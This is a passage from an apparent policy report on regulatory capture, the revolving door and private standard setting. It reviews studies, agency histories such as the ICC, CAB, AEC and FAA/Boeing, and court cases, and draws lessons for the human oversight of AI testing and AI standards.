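Former officials can also be worth hiring for their contacts, whatever they did in office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell immediately and lastingly by 24%, and by more if the senator was more senior. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the study,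 which also found a sharp fall in revenue for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. This makes it less likely that clients were already leaving before the senators did.

The study measured only what clients paid, and they may have paid for meetings that changed nothing. About three-quarters of the revenue also remained, and some of it may have been payment for expertise. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms that employ former regulators are more likely to win government contracts, but they doubt that personal connections are the reason.

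Agencies can have their own interest in their officials' moves to industry. Incerti (2025) found that Japanese ministries direct benefits toward firms that hire their civil servants, which keeps the civil servants attractive to employers over the long term. If so, an official with no plans to leave might favour a firm to help colleagues, and comparing officials who leave with those who stay would not reveal this favouritism.

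### Tougher lawyers and more accurate analysts

The best-known evidence for the skill hypothesis comes from the SEC, which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracks 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Of these, 196 were still at the SEC when data collection ended, 103 had left for private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

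The researchers measured toughness by the damages, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They didn't use wins because 93% of cases settled, and a settlement can be harsh or gentle. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms were associated with larger awards than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures.

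The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of SEC specialisation, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28% higher damages and with criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive being about 7% more likely. These firms have the most use for an SEC lawyer's expertise but also the most to gain from a friendly one, so the leniency hypothesis predicts that the lawyers who joined them would have been the most lenient.

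The exceptions were future employees of specialist firms, who did worse on some measures if they worked in Washington or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues read this as some evidence of favour-seeking. They found no systematic difference in a smaller set of lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged. A lawyer could have dropped a case against a prospective client and been tough in the remaining cases. To address this, the researchers looked at heavily publicised cases, where a lawyer would find it hard not to file charges and would have to do any favours through lighter penalties. They found no sign of such leniency, which is helpful but indirect evidence. The study also did not cover how SEC staff write rules, which is closer to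 the work of a standards body.

In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Elisabeth Kempf summarizes her study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. The analysts rated securities that investment banks had put together and sold. Kempf estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an analyst's chance of getting a job at one of these banks improved accuracy by 38–44%. Apparently, the banks wanted good analysts, so analysts worked harder to get hired.

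However, Kempf found that departing analysts did not outperform their colleagues on securities from the bank that later hired them. According to ProMarket, their performance on those securities got worse in the last year before they left. The leniency hypothesis predicts this timing, although Kempf's study mostly supports the skill hypothesis.

Evidence on bank regulators is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace the careers of federal and state bank regulators, and found that more people moved between government and banking when enforcement was intense. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) suggest in *Closing the Revolving Door* that regulators may learn more then and become more valuable to employers. That fits the skill hypothesis, but a bank in trouble with its regulator might also want someone who knows the people in charge. Records of job moves cannot show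 whether banks hired regulators for their skills or their connections.

Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial firms' risk fell over the quarter after they hired former regulators. If firms hired these people to get away with taking more risk, risk should have risen. But a firm that has already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator as part of that effort, in which case the hire did not cause the fall.

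### Restrictions on leaving

A cooling-off period lets researchers study what happens when an industry job becomes less attractive. Senior US federal employees may take a job with a firm they regulated, but they may not contact their former agency on the firm's behalf for one year after leaving. The ban applies only to employees whose base pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021).

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained almost 22 million yearly pay records covering 2004 to 2021. If employees didn't care about the ban, the number of them at each salary should change smoothly around the salary cut-off where the ban begins. In 33 of the 166 agencies studied, an unusual number of people earned just under the cut-off. After allowing for the clusters that naturally form at the top of each pay grade, the researchers estimated that about half of the staff in those 33 agencies respond to the incentive.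 An employee at the margin gives up about $6,400 a year to stay below the cut-off.

The SEC provides a good check because its staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended. Employees just under the threshold were also more likely to leave the government and, after leaving, to become lobbyists.

A sacrifice of $6,400 is good evidence that people value an industry job, but not that they do favours to get one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has a cluster too, but it compiles economic statistics and has no companies to be lenient toward. Kalmenovitz and colleagues therefore looked for leniency in two other ways.

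The study compared SEC enforcement lawyers just above and just below the ban's threshold, before and after 2014. Those above became subject to the ban, which worsened their prospects in industry. Relative to lawyers just below, they then brought more enforcement actions, more contested cases and more fraud cases. This supports the leniency hypothesis. However, lawyers could partly choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share just below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards, so the few who remained above may never have wanted an industry job and may always have been stricter.

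This result and what deHaan and colleagues found at the same agency could both be true, even though they look like opposites. Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted the actions each lawyer brought, whereas deHaan and colleagues measured how harsh the outcomes were in cases that were brought. A lawyer who hopes to join a law firm might bring fewer cases and fight them harder.

Their evidence on rules compares agencies, not individual employees. The 33 agencies had about 15% fewer regulations that require paperwork than the others, or around nine fewer than the average of 60. Each regulation also took less of the public's time, on average. But the 33 agencies differ from the rest in many ways, such as being more independent of the White House and dealing with industries that pay better and lobby more. Any of these differences could explain why they have fewer rules, and nobody has shown that the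 employees who kept their pay down wrote the less burdensome rules.

Congress has a similar pay line. Congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary are banned from contacting former colleagues for one year, and a 2007 law tightened that ban. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff then began to cluster below the line. One former aide reportedly told an employer, "Don't give me this particular pay increase". Staff who moved below the line were about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists immediately after leaving, compared with an average of 1.5% a year. Cain and Drutman (2014) had found that fewer staff above the line became lobbyists, and concluded that the ban worked. Wirsching objects that future lobbyists had moved below the line.

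Others avoid the rules by not registering as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (2020) estimates that unregistered former congressional officials could account for 4.9% of the growth in lobbying revenue, compared with 24% for registered ones. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026) counted 866 moves from Congress to lobbying in 2025, more than the previous record of 777 in 2007. Such moves usually rise in the year after a presidential election, and there might have been even more without the law, so the record does not show that the law failed.

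Bans with fewer loopholes do reduce these moves. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared American states that adopted cooling-off laws with states that had not yet done so or never did. The laws cut the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to 2.2%. They also reduced the number of new candidates for office by about 15% and left more candidates unopposed. Moderates dropped out more than candidates with strong ideologies. The evidence on whether candidates became less able was mixed.

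*Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025), an Italian study, reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that a cooling-off law mostly deterred people with less education and skill. Many of the jobs it closed to them were in state-owned companies and the bureaucracy, and were useful to politicians with poor prospects elsewhere. Whether a ban deters the best people or the worst apparently depends on who wanted the forbidden jobs. Private firms compete for people who can test AI models, so the American result is probably the better guide for AI.

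Very few studies look at what happens to policy. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe one by Law and Long (2012), which found that restrictions on state utility commissioners temporarily lowered electricity prices for industrial customers but had no effect on prices for households or shops. Fisman and colleagues describe another, Brancaccio and Kang's (2025) study of state limits on the later jobs of officials who help issue municipal bonds. Bonds had simpler designs after the limits took effect, which suggests that the banks selling them had lost some influence.

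Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model of federal careers to estimate the effect of other policies. Doubling the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of federal workers by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The model assumes that leniency raises an official's pay in industry, so it cannot be evidence for the leniency hypothesis. The effects are small partly because employees can keep their pay below the salary threshold for the ban. A limit based on an employee's work would be harder to avoid than one based on salary. But an AI lab that hires an agency's tester to do research loses little if that person cannot contact the agency for a year.

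### Why the results differ

Whether a study finds leniency depends largely on whether the researchers could isolate the firm that later hired the official.

| People | What researchers measured | Treatment of the future employer | Treatment of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Approvals and later citations | More lenient | Patents of higher average quality |
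| Credit analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues) | Ratings compared with other agencies' | Inflated ratings | No inflation found |
| Rating analysts (Kempf) | Accuracy of ratings | No better than colleagues | More accurate |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Penalties in cases already filed | Not isolated | Tougher overall |
| SEC lawyers (Kalmenovitz and colleagues) | Number and type of actions | Not isolated | More actions once the ban applied |

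All three studies that compared the treatment of a future employer with that of other firms found that people favoured the future employer, or at least judged it less well. In two of the three, the same people did better work than their colleagues when judging other firms. An average over all of a person's decisions can therefore seem to support the skill hypothesis while hiding a favour to one firm.

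Discretion also matters. A patent examiner makes most decisions alone and out of sight. An SEC lawyer who has filed a public case faces opposing lawyers, a judge and perhaps reporters, so leniency is more likely earlier, when the lawyer decides whether to file. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes the related argument that these moves can be more desirable at some agencies than at others.

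The studies could also examine only decisions with measurable results. A patent collects citations, and an inaccurate credit rating eventually becomes obvious. It is much harder to tell whether a regulation was too weak, which may be why researchers know much more about individual cases than about rules.

Testing AI models shares the features that made leniency possible in patent examination and credit rating. Each test report concerns one lab's model, so a tester who hopes to work at that lab knows whom the report will affect. Testers can also decide how long to search for a dangerous ability and how to describe an ambiguous result. But they usually work in teams, and a colleague with no interest in joining the lab may notice if someone stops searching early.

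Leniency would be difficult to detect. Having an 80% chance of distinguishing an approval rate of 71% from one of 63%, at the usual level of significance, takes about 540 decisions of each kind. An agency that tested 40 models a year, half of them from its testers' future employers, would need 27 years to make that many decisions. Testing agencies also have no reason to assign models to testers at random. The method that Cornaggia and colleagues used is more practical. If the American and British testing units examined the same models separately, researchers could check whether one regularly missed what the other found.

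Drafting a standard differs from these jobs because a standard applies to every lab, a committee agrees on the text, and no clause belongs to one person. Some drafters also already work for a company with an interest in the standard, so they could take its side without hoping for a future job. The municipal bond officials are the closest comparison, since they too made technical choices about a document that outsiders seldom read. Researchers could look for needless complexity in an AI test by comparing the length and cost of successive drafts.

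## Histories of US regulators: when triangles formed and when they broke

Career records can reveal favours by individual officials, but they leave out Congress, which is one corner of every iron triangle. Agency histories cover all three corners, often over decades. The federal agencies for railroads, airlines, nuclear power and aircraft safety each grew close to the industry they regulated. The airline and nuclear power alliances collapsed in the 1970s, while both industries were still powerful.

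### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railroads overcharged them. For thirty years these customers were the commission's main supporters and the railroads its main opponents. Between 1911 and 1917 the commission refused most of the general rate increases that the railroads wanted. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) explains why it then changed sides. By 1920 the commission had ended the worst abuses, so its old supporters lost interest, and the new presidents had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. The railroads, meanwhile, had decided to accept the commission instead of fighting it. An agency without political support can lose its budget and powers, so the commission turned to the railroads.

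Congress often gave this partnership what it wanted. It extended the ICC's power to trucks in 1935 and to barges in 1940, as the railroads had urged, over objections from farm groups, most barge lines and, at first, most truckers. A 1948 law let the commission exempt the railroads' joint price-setting from antitrust law. In 1950 the president sent Congress almost identical plans to strengthen the chairmen of several commissions, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan 66 to 13 after railroad witnesses dominated the hearings. Huntington thought this vote was perhaps the best demonstration of the railroads' influence. But the Senate also rejected the Federal Communications Commission plan that day, 50 to 23, though the railroads had no obvious stake in it.

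Huntington argued that the railroads got generous rates in return for their support. From 1924 to 1929, freight rates stood at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. When prices dropped by another 30% in the Depression, the commission slightly raised rates. But a 1920 law had required the commission to set rates that gave railroads a fair return on their investment, so it may have been obeying Congress rather than rewarding the railroads.

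The ICC's treatment of trucks is harder to explain that way. It often let railroads charge competitive rates that covered only the extra cost of carrying the goods, but it made truckers cover a share of their fixed costs as well. If a shipment added $60 to a carrier's costs and its share of the fixed costs was $40, a railroad could charge $60 while a trucker had to charge $100.

Of the 116 people who have served on the ICC or the board that replaced it, 26 later worked for carriers they had regulated, according to Railway Age's *A Regulator/Railroad Revolving Door* (2021). One of them, Linda Morgan, had favoured Union Pacific in 82% of 193 votes and then became one of its lawyers. Frank Wilner, who compiled these figures, does not allege a deal. The figures also lack the comparison that made the patent studies convincing, so Morgan's colleagues may have voted for Union Pacific just as often.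 Huntington's explanation does not require a revolving door, because a commission that needs allies would lean toward the railroads even if none of its members wanted to work for one.

By 1952 the arrangement seemed to be failing. Trucks and aircraft were taking the railroads' business, and the commission had made enemies of the truckers. The Supreme Court had upheld it in about 93% of cases in the late 1930s but only 74% in the late 1940s. Huntington wanted to move the commission's regulatory work to the Commerce Department and defended the proposal in *The ICC Re-Examined*. But the commission survived for another four decades, partly because it won over some of its enemies. Established trucking companies found that the ICC protected them from new competitors, and by the 1970s they were among the strongest defenders of regulation. Congress freed most rail and truck prices in 1980 and abolished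 the commission in 1995.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The triangle's three corners were the board, the airlines with their unions, and the commerce committees of Congress.

A cartel, in which companies agree not to compete, needs constant repair because each member can gain by cheating. Mahoney (2025) describes one such repair in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*. Airlines had to charge board-approved fares, but they sold many tickets through independent agents and found they could encourage those agents to give discounts. Congress banned the discounts in 1952.

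Academic economists had criticised these rules for years. Their best evidence came from airlines that flew within a single state and so escaped the board's control. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* reports that fares were half as high in states with little regulation. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* (2012) recounts that the criticism had spread to think tanks and government economists by the mid-1970s. Senator Edward Kennedy then held public hearings on the board. He chaired a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, which had no long-standing bargain with the airlines to protect.

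The people who took the system apart came from universities, not airlines. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor, helped design the hearings. Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist, became head of the CAB in 1977 and began loosening its rules before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984.

Political scientists had expected iron triangles to preserve such rules. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Derthick and Quirk set out to explain how a scattered public interest beat powerful companies and unions in several industries within five years. They gave much of the credit to ideas. An essay from the Hoover Institution also lists lucky circumstances, including dissent inside the agency and a split among the defenders of regulation. United, the largest domestic airline, came to support reform while most of its rivals still opposed it.

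Peltzman and other economists preferred the explanation that regulated industries stopped defending regulation because it no longer earned them much. This fits the railroads, whose profits from regulation had largely disappeared by the 1970s. It doesn't fit trucking, which lost its protection at about the same time as the railroads even though the ICC was still keeping trucking prices up and new firms out.

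Mahoney attributes this to changes in Congress. Until the 1970s, committee chairs got their posts by seniority and could keep them for decades, so a chair could promise an industry many years of protection in return for political support. In the early 1970s, House and Senate Democrats weakened the chairs, largely because southern chairmen had blocked civil rights and welfare bills. Subcommittees multiplied, and nobody could promise such lasting protection any more. When new competitors found ways around the old rules, industries had nobody who could reliably arrange another repair like the one in 1952.

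This explains the timing well and applies to several industries. It does not explain why Congress chose competition over some other reform, so the economists' ideas probably mattered too. Mahoney adds that once the old bargains had ended, industries relied more on jobs after government to reward officials. If so, breaking an iron triangle may make the revolving door more important.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its joint committee

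In 1946 Congress gave control of atomic energy to a five-member civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and set up an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both chambers, to oversee it. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954, so the two government corners of this triangle existed before much of the industrial corner. The industrial corner came to include reactor makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse, electric utilities, and the contractors that ran government laboratories and weapons plants. After 1954 the AEC had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

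The committee's power came largely from information. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which considers the committee as a model for intelligence oversight, describes how it obtained and controlled that information. By law the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee saw restricted data that no other committee could see. From 1954 it could demand atomic information from any government agency and classify information of its own. Stuart Symington spent eighteen years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were, and had to join the joint committee in 1971 to find out.

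Few other members of Congress knew enough to argue, and the procedure gave them little chance to. Every bill on atomic energy went to the joint committee, which sent the same text to the House and the Senate. If the two chambers passed different versions, members of the joint committee usually negotiated the compromise among themselves. From 1951 the AEC also had to show the committee certain decisions in advance, such as plans to share restricted data with another country, so that Congress had time to block them. The committee rarely needed to use this power because it had usually settled the matter with the AEC in private.

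In this case a committee dominated the AEC, whereas historians of other agencies usually ask how an industry gained control of its regulator. During the 1950s the committee pushed a cautious AEC to build more and faster. When AEC chairman Lewis Strauss withheld information from the committee, senators fought him until he declined another term. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency. Committee member Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that it was no longer clear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency.

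People also moved between the committee, the AEC and the industry. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, became an AEC commissioner in 1962. Kenneth Davis, who ran the AEC's reactor development, left for Bechtel, which built nuclear plants, and Hosmer led a nuclear industry lobby after leaving Congress. But the members already believed in nuclear power, so it is hard to tell whether the prospect of a job changed anyone's behaviour. The scholars Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its "positive sense of mission" was its main distinguishing feature.

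They also judged that under ordinary committees the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. Whether this served the public depends on what one thinks of nuclear power. The secrecy about safety is harder to defend. In 1965 the AEC decided not to publish an updated study of what a severe reactor accident could do, although the new estimates were much worse than the old ones. It released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Laffont and Tirole's theory predicts this kind of concealment, though the AEC had its own programme to protect and did not need an industry bribe.

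The alliance began to lose control when nuclear power moved from secret laboratories to sites near towns. The AEC had to license private plants in hearings where neighbours could object, and the objectors gradually found experts, some from the AEC's own laboratories. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at its Livermore laboratory, argued that its radiation limits were far too loose. In hearings that began in 1972, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that included physicists, questioned AEC engineers about the emergency cooling of reactors, and several of the engineers shared the group's doubts. Objectors also won in court in 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs* that the AEC itself had to weigh a plant's environmental effects in its hearings, even when nobody raised them.

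The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power a leading example in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called an arrangement like the joint committee's a "policy monopoly", which rests on a favourable public image of the subject and on rules that limit who takes part in decisions. The image and the rules reinforce each other. While people associated atomic energy with progress and cheap electricity, few outsiders wanted a say. Once people also associated it with radiation and accidents, opponents took the subject to courts, state governments and other committees, where they attracted more attention and made its image worse. This explains why a monopoly can last for decades and then collapse in a few years. To test the theory, Baumgartner and Jones tracked press coverage and congressional hearings, and found that both had turned critical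 well before the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

Rivals inside Congress then took over the committee's jurisdiction. The House Appropriations Committee had always resisted it, and the two had a stormy relationship, according to Power Magazine. During the energy shortages of 1973–74, supporters of other energy sources joined the critics, according to a history quoted by Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog. The AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had reorganised the agency's staff in 1973 without the committee's permission, which earlier chairs would not have risked.

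In October 1974 the House gave another committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear programmes. A law signed that autumn split the AEC into a safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a research agency. Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977.

The new regulator still drew much of its staff from the old agency and relied on utilities and reactor makers for much of its technical information. One committee had lost its monopoly over nuclear policy, but the government still needed the industry's knowledge.

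### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American aircraft design before anyone can sell it, but it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work for more than fifty years. Its own staff is small, and a company's engineers usually know an aircraft better than anyone else. Under a scheme the FAA introduced in 2005, a manufacturer runs and pays a unit of its own employees who check designs for the government.

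Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and a false reading set it off on both flights. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), some Boeing employees who worked for the FAA raised important safety problems inside the company but did not report them to the FAA, and no rule required them to.

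In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure", though the survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. A cooling-off period would have done nothing about this pressure, because the employees already worked in industry. The FAA also had the usual kind of revolving door. Ali Bahrami, its safety chief at the time of the crashes, had gone from the FAA to an aerospace trade association and back.

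The House investigators blamed "regulatory capture", and some of their evidence supports this. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cable and on the Boeing 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey, 56% of employees in the certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. But ignorance seems to explain the MCAS failure at least as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. A regulator in that position may approve a dangerous design without trying to please anyone.

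An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical than the House report, finding in January 2020 that the certification process was effective and that delegation was an important part of it. The House report came from the Democratic majority's staff, who had a political reason to be harsh on a Republican administration's agency, although much of the certification took place under President Obama. The FAA replied that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. American aviation was very safe in those years, which makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails.

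A few weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. After the crashes, Congress let the FAA vet the employees whom manufacturers choose for this work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with it. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, then let Boeing resume part of it in September 2025. Despite these changes, the FAA still relied on Boeing's employees because it had no other large supply of people who understood the company's aircraft. An AI testing agency that relied on a lab's employees to run its tests could become dependent on them in the same way.

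### Reputation at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also depends on companies for data, since drug makers run most of the trials of their own products. Yet the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency became one of the world's most powerful regulators and that companies feared it. He attributed this to its reputation, or what doctors, scientists, legislators and patients believed about its competence and purpose.

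The FDA's handling of thalidomide, a sedative, did much to establish this reputation. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because its American distributor had not shown that it was safe. It turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey became famous, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. After that, a politician who attacked the agency risked looking careless about children's lives, and a company that misled its reviewers might face more suspicion over every later drug.

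The FDA needs companies' data, but it decides which trials count as proof, and its own staff review the results. At the FAA, Boeing's employees often judged the evidence as well as producing it. This difference in who judges the evidence may matter more than whether either agency's officials later went to work for industry.

Mahoney notes that large drug companies get faster approvals than small ones, which a critic could cite as evidence of capture. Carpenter had argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that this pattern can arise at an agency that nobody has captured, for example because reviewers know more about an experienced company. The FDA has also become more dependent on industry money since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs. An agency that guards its reputation may also be too slow, because deaths from an approved drug make the news,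 while deaths among people waiting for a good drug rarely do.

### Why some triangles broke

Several pressures can weaken an alliance, but each was also present, at least in part, in an alliance that lasted a long time.

| Pressure | ICC | CAB | AEC | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival committees | Little threat before the 1970s | Kennedy's subcommittee | Appropriations throughout, others from 1974 | Little challenge before the crashes |
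| Critics with expertise | Truckers, antitrust officials | Economists | Physicists, the AEC's own scientists | FAA specialists, whom managers overruled |
| Accidents | Unimportant | Unimportant | The worst came after the break | Two crashes |
| Courts | More defeats by 1950 | Minor role | Major defeat in 1971 | Minor role |
| Splits in the industry | Truckers fought it, then defended it | United supported reform | Other energy industries joined the critics | Boeing had no large American rival in airliners |
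| Result | Lasted until about 1980 | Abolished | Abolished | Changed but continuing |

Accidents seem to do less to break these alliances than one might expect. The nuclear alliance broke up before Three Mile Island, and the FAA still delegates work to Boeing after two crashes. Attention also fades quickly after a crisis. In an example from the political scientist John Kingdon, repeated in a Wilson Center paper, interest in energy policy rose after the 1973 oil embargo, faded within a few years and returned only with the petrol queues of 1979. A disaster probably does most damage to an alliance when critics already have a proposal and a committee willing to hear it.

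Expertise helped critics most when the alliance did not control the evidence. Economists could compare the CAB's fares with fares inside California, and nuclear critics could question AEC engineers under oath. The FAA's own specialists understood some of the risks, but their managers could overrule them in private. Access to the courts also helped nuclear critics, because hearings and lawsuits forced the AEC to explain itself. The ICC often lost in the Supreme Court, but those defeats did not attract a new audience, and the commission carried on.

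A regulator can end a split in the industry if it has something to offer the dissenting firms. The ICC could offer established truckers protection from newcomers. If small AI developers object to a standard that the big labs wrote, an exemption or a seat on the committee might likewise win some of them over.

Rival committees are the factor most clearly connected to the two collapses. Kennedy and the House reformers of 1974 could gain attention or jurisdiction by attacking an arrangement that other legislators had built. But both collapses followed the same weakening of committee chairs, so they are not independent evidence. Perhaps any large alliance would have struggled in Congress in the 1970s, whatever its critics or the courts did. That would still matter for AI, because several congressional committees now claim part of AI policy and none has anything like the joint committee's monopoly.

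We can't use these histories to estimate how often industries come to dominate their regulators, because scholars chose agencies where something striking had happened. Suppose that industries dominate 10 out of 100 agencies, and that historians write books about 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. Someone who read all twelve books would conclude that industries dominate two-thirds of agencies, when the true share is a tenth. Famous cases also produce hearings and lawsuits full of documents, while an agency that quietly resists its industry may leave few records for historians. The histories could instead understate how often industries dominate regulators if the most successful alliances never attract attention.

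Comparing agencies on a measure that exists for all of them reduces this problem. Weingast (1978) compared the budgets that Congress gave several agencies. The patterns showed that groups other than the regulated producers had influence, which is evidence against both Bernstein's life cycle and the idea that regulation is a cartel from the start. Weingast called the results tentative, and a budget is only a rough guide to whom an agency serves.

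## Histories of private standard setters and self-regulators

The companies in these agency histories had to win over government officials. In a private standards body, a company's own employees can sit on the committees, draft the text and vote on it, so their presence alone does not prove control. A group of firms controls such a body when it can get results that the other members would reject if they knew the facts or had an equal say. Two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s show in unusual detail how firms have done this, because the lawsuits forced people to hand over letters and testify.

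### The boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit association that had over 90,000 members in the early 1980s. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the work on its technical codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. One paragraph of the code covered the low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water falls to the bottom of the visible gauge. A boiler with too little water can overheat or even explode.

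A company called McDonnell & Miller had more than 70% of the market for these devices. A newer rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version that waited briefly before cutting the fuel, because bubbling water can seem to drop when it has not. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) sets out what happened next:

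1. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive at a boiler insurance company.
2. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent it.
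3. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman. He treated his reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.
4. Hardin wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" of a safe water level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME's stationery.
5. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

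Hardin's reasoning was faulty, since an installer could place a delayed cutoff high enough to stop the fuel in time. When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, and many customers avoided Hydrolevel's product. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974, did not discover that James had helped to write the original question, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything for salvage value except the lawsuit itself.

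ASME argued that it should not have to pay for a scheme that it had neither approved nor gained from. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three, mainly because ASME's reputation had led customers to believe the letter, and ASME was best placed to prevent a repeat. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million. McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer had settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively.

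Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had put the whole organisation at risk. The case doesn't show that companies usually ran ASME's committees, but the fraudulent answer probably wasn't a single lapse by James either. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping him on for his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and called this a planned strategy.

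James held both jobs at once, so a cooling-off period would have made no difference. McDonnell & Miller got what it wanted through an interpretation of the code, without changing the text, so a researcher who compared successive drafts with the company's requests would have found nothing. ASME responded by publishing its written interpretations so that outsiders could spot mistakes. People who run AI tests will also have to interpret their own rules, for example when a model completes most of a dangerous task but needs a hint. Publishing those decisions would be an easy precaution.

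### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which in 1980 let builders run electrical wires through steel tubing, known as conduit. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic too, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

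Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, worked with other steel interests to defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote no, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel interests paid over $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses, or about $435 per recruit. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the other members supported the proposal by 390 to 164.

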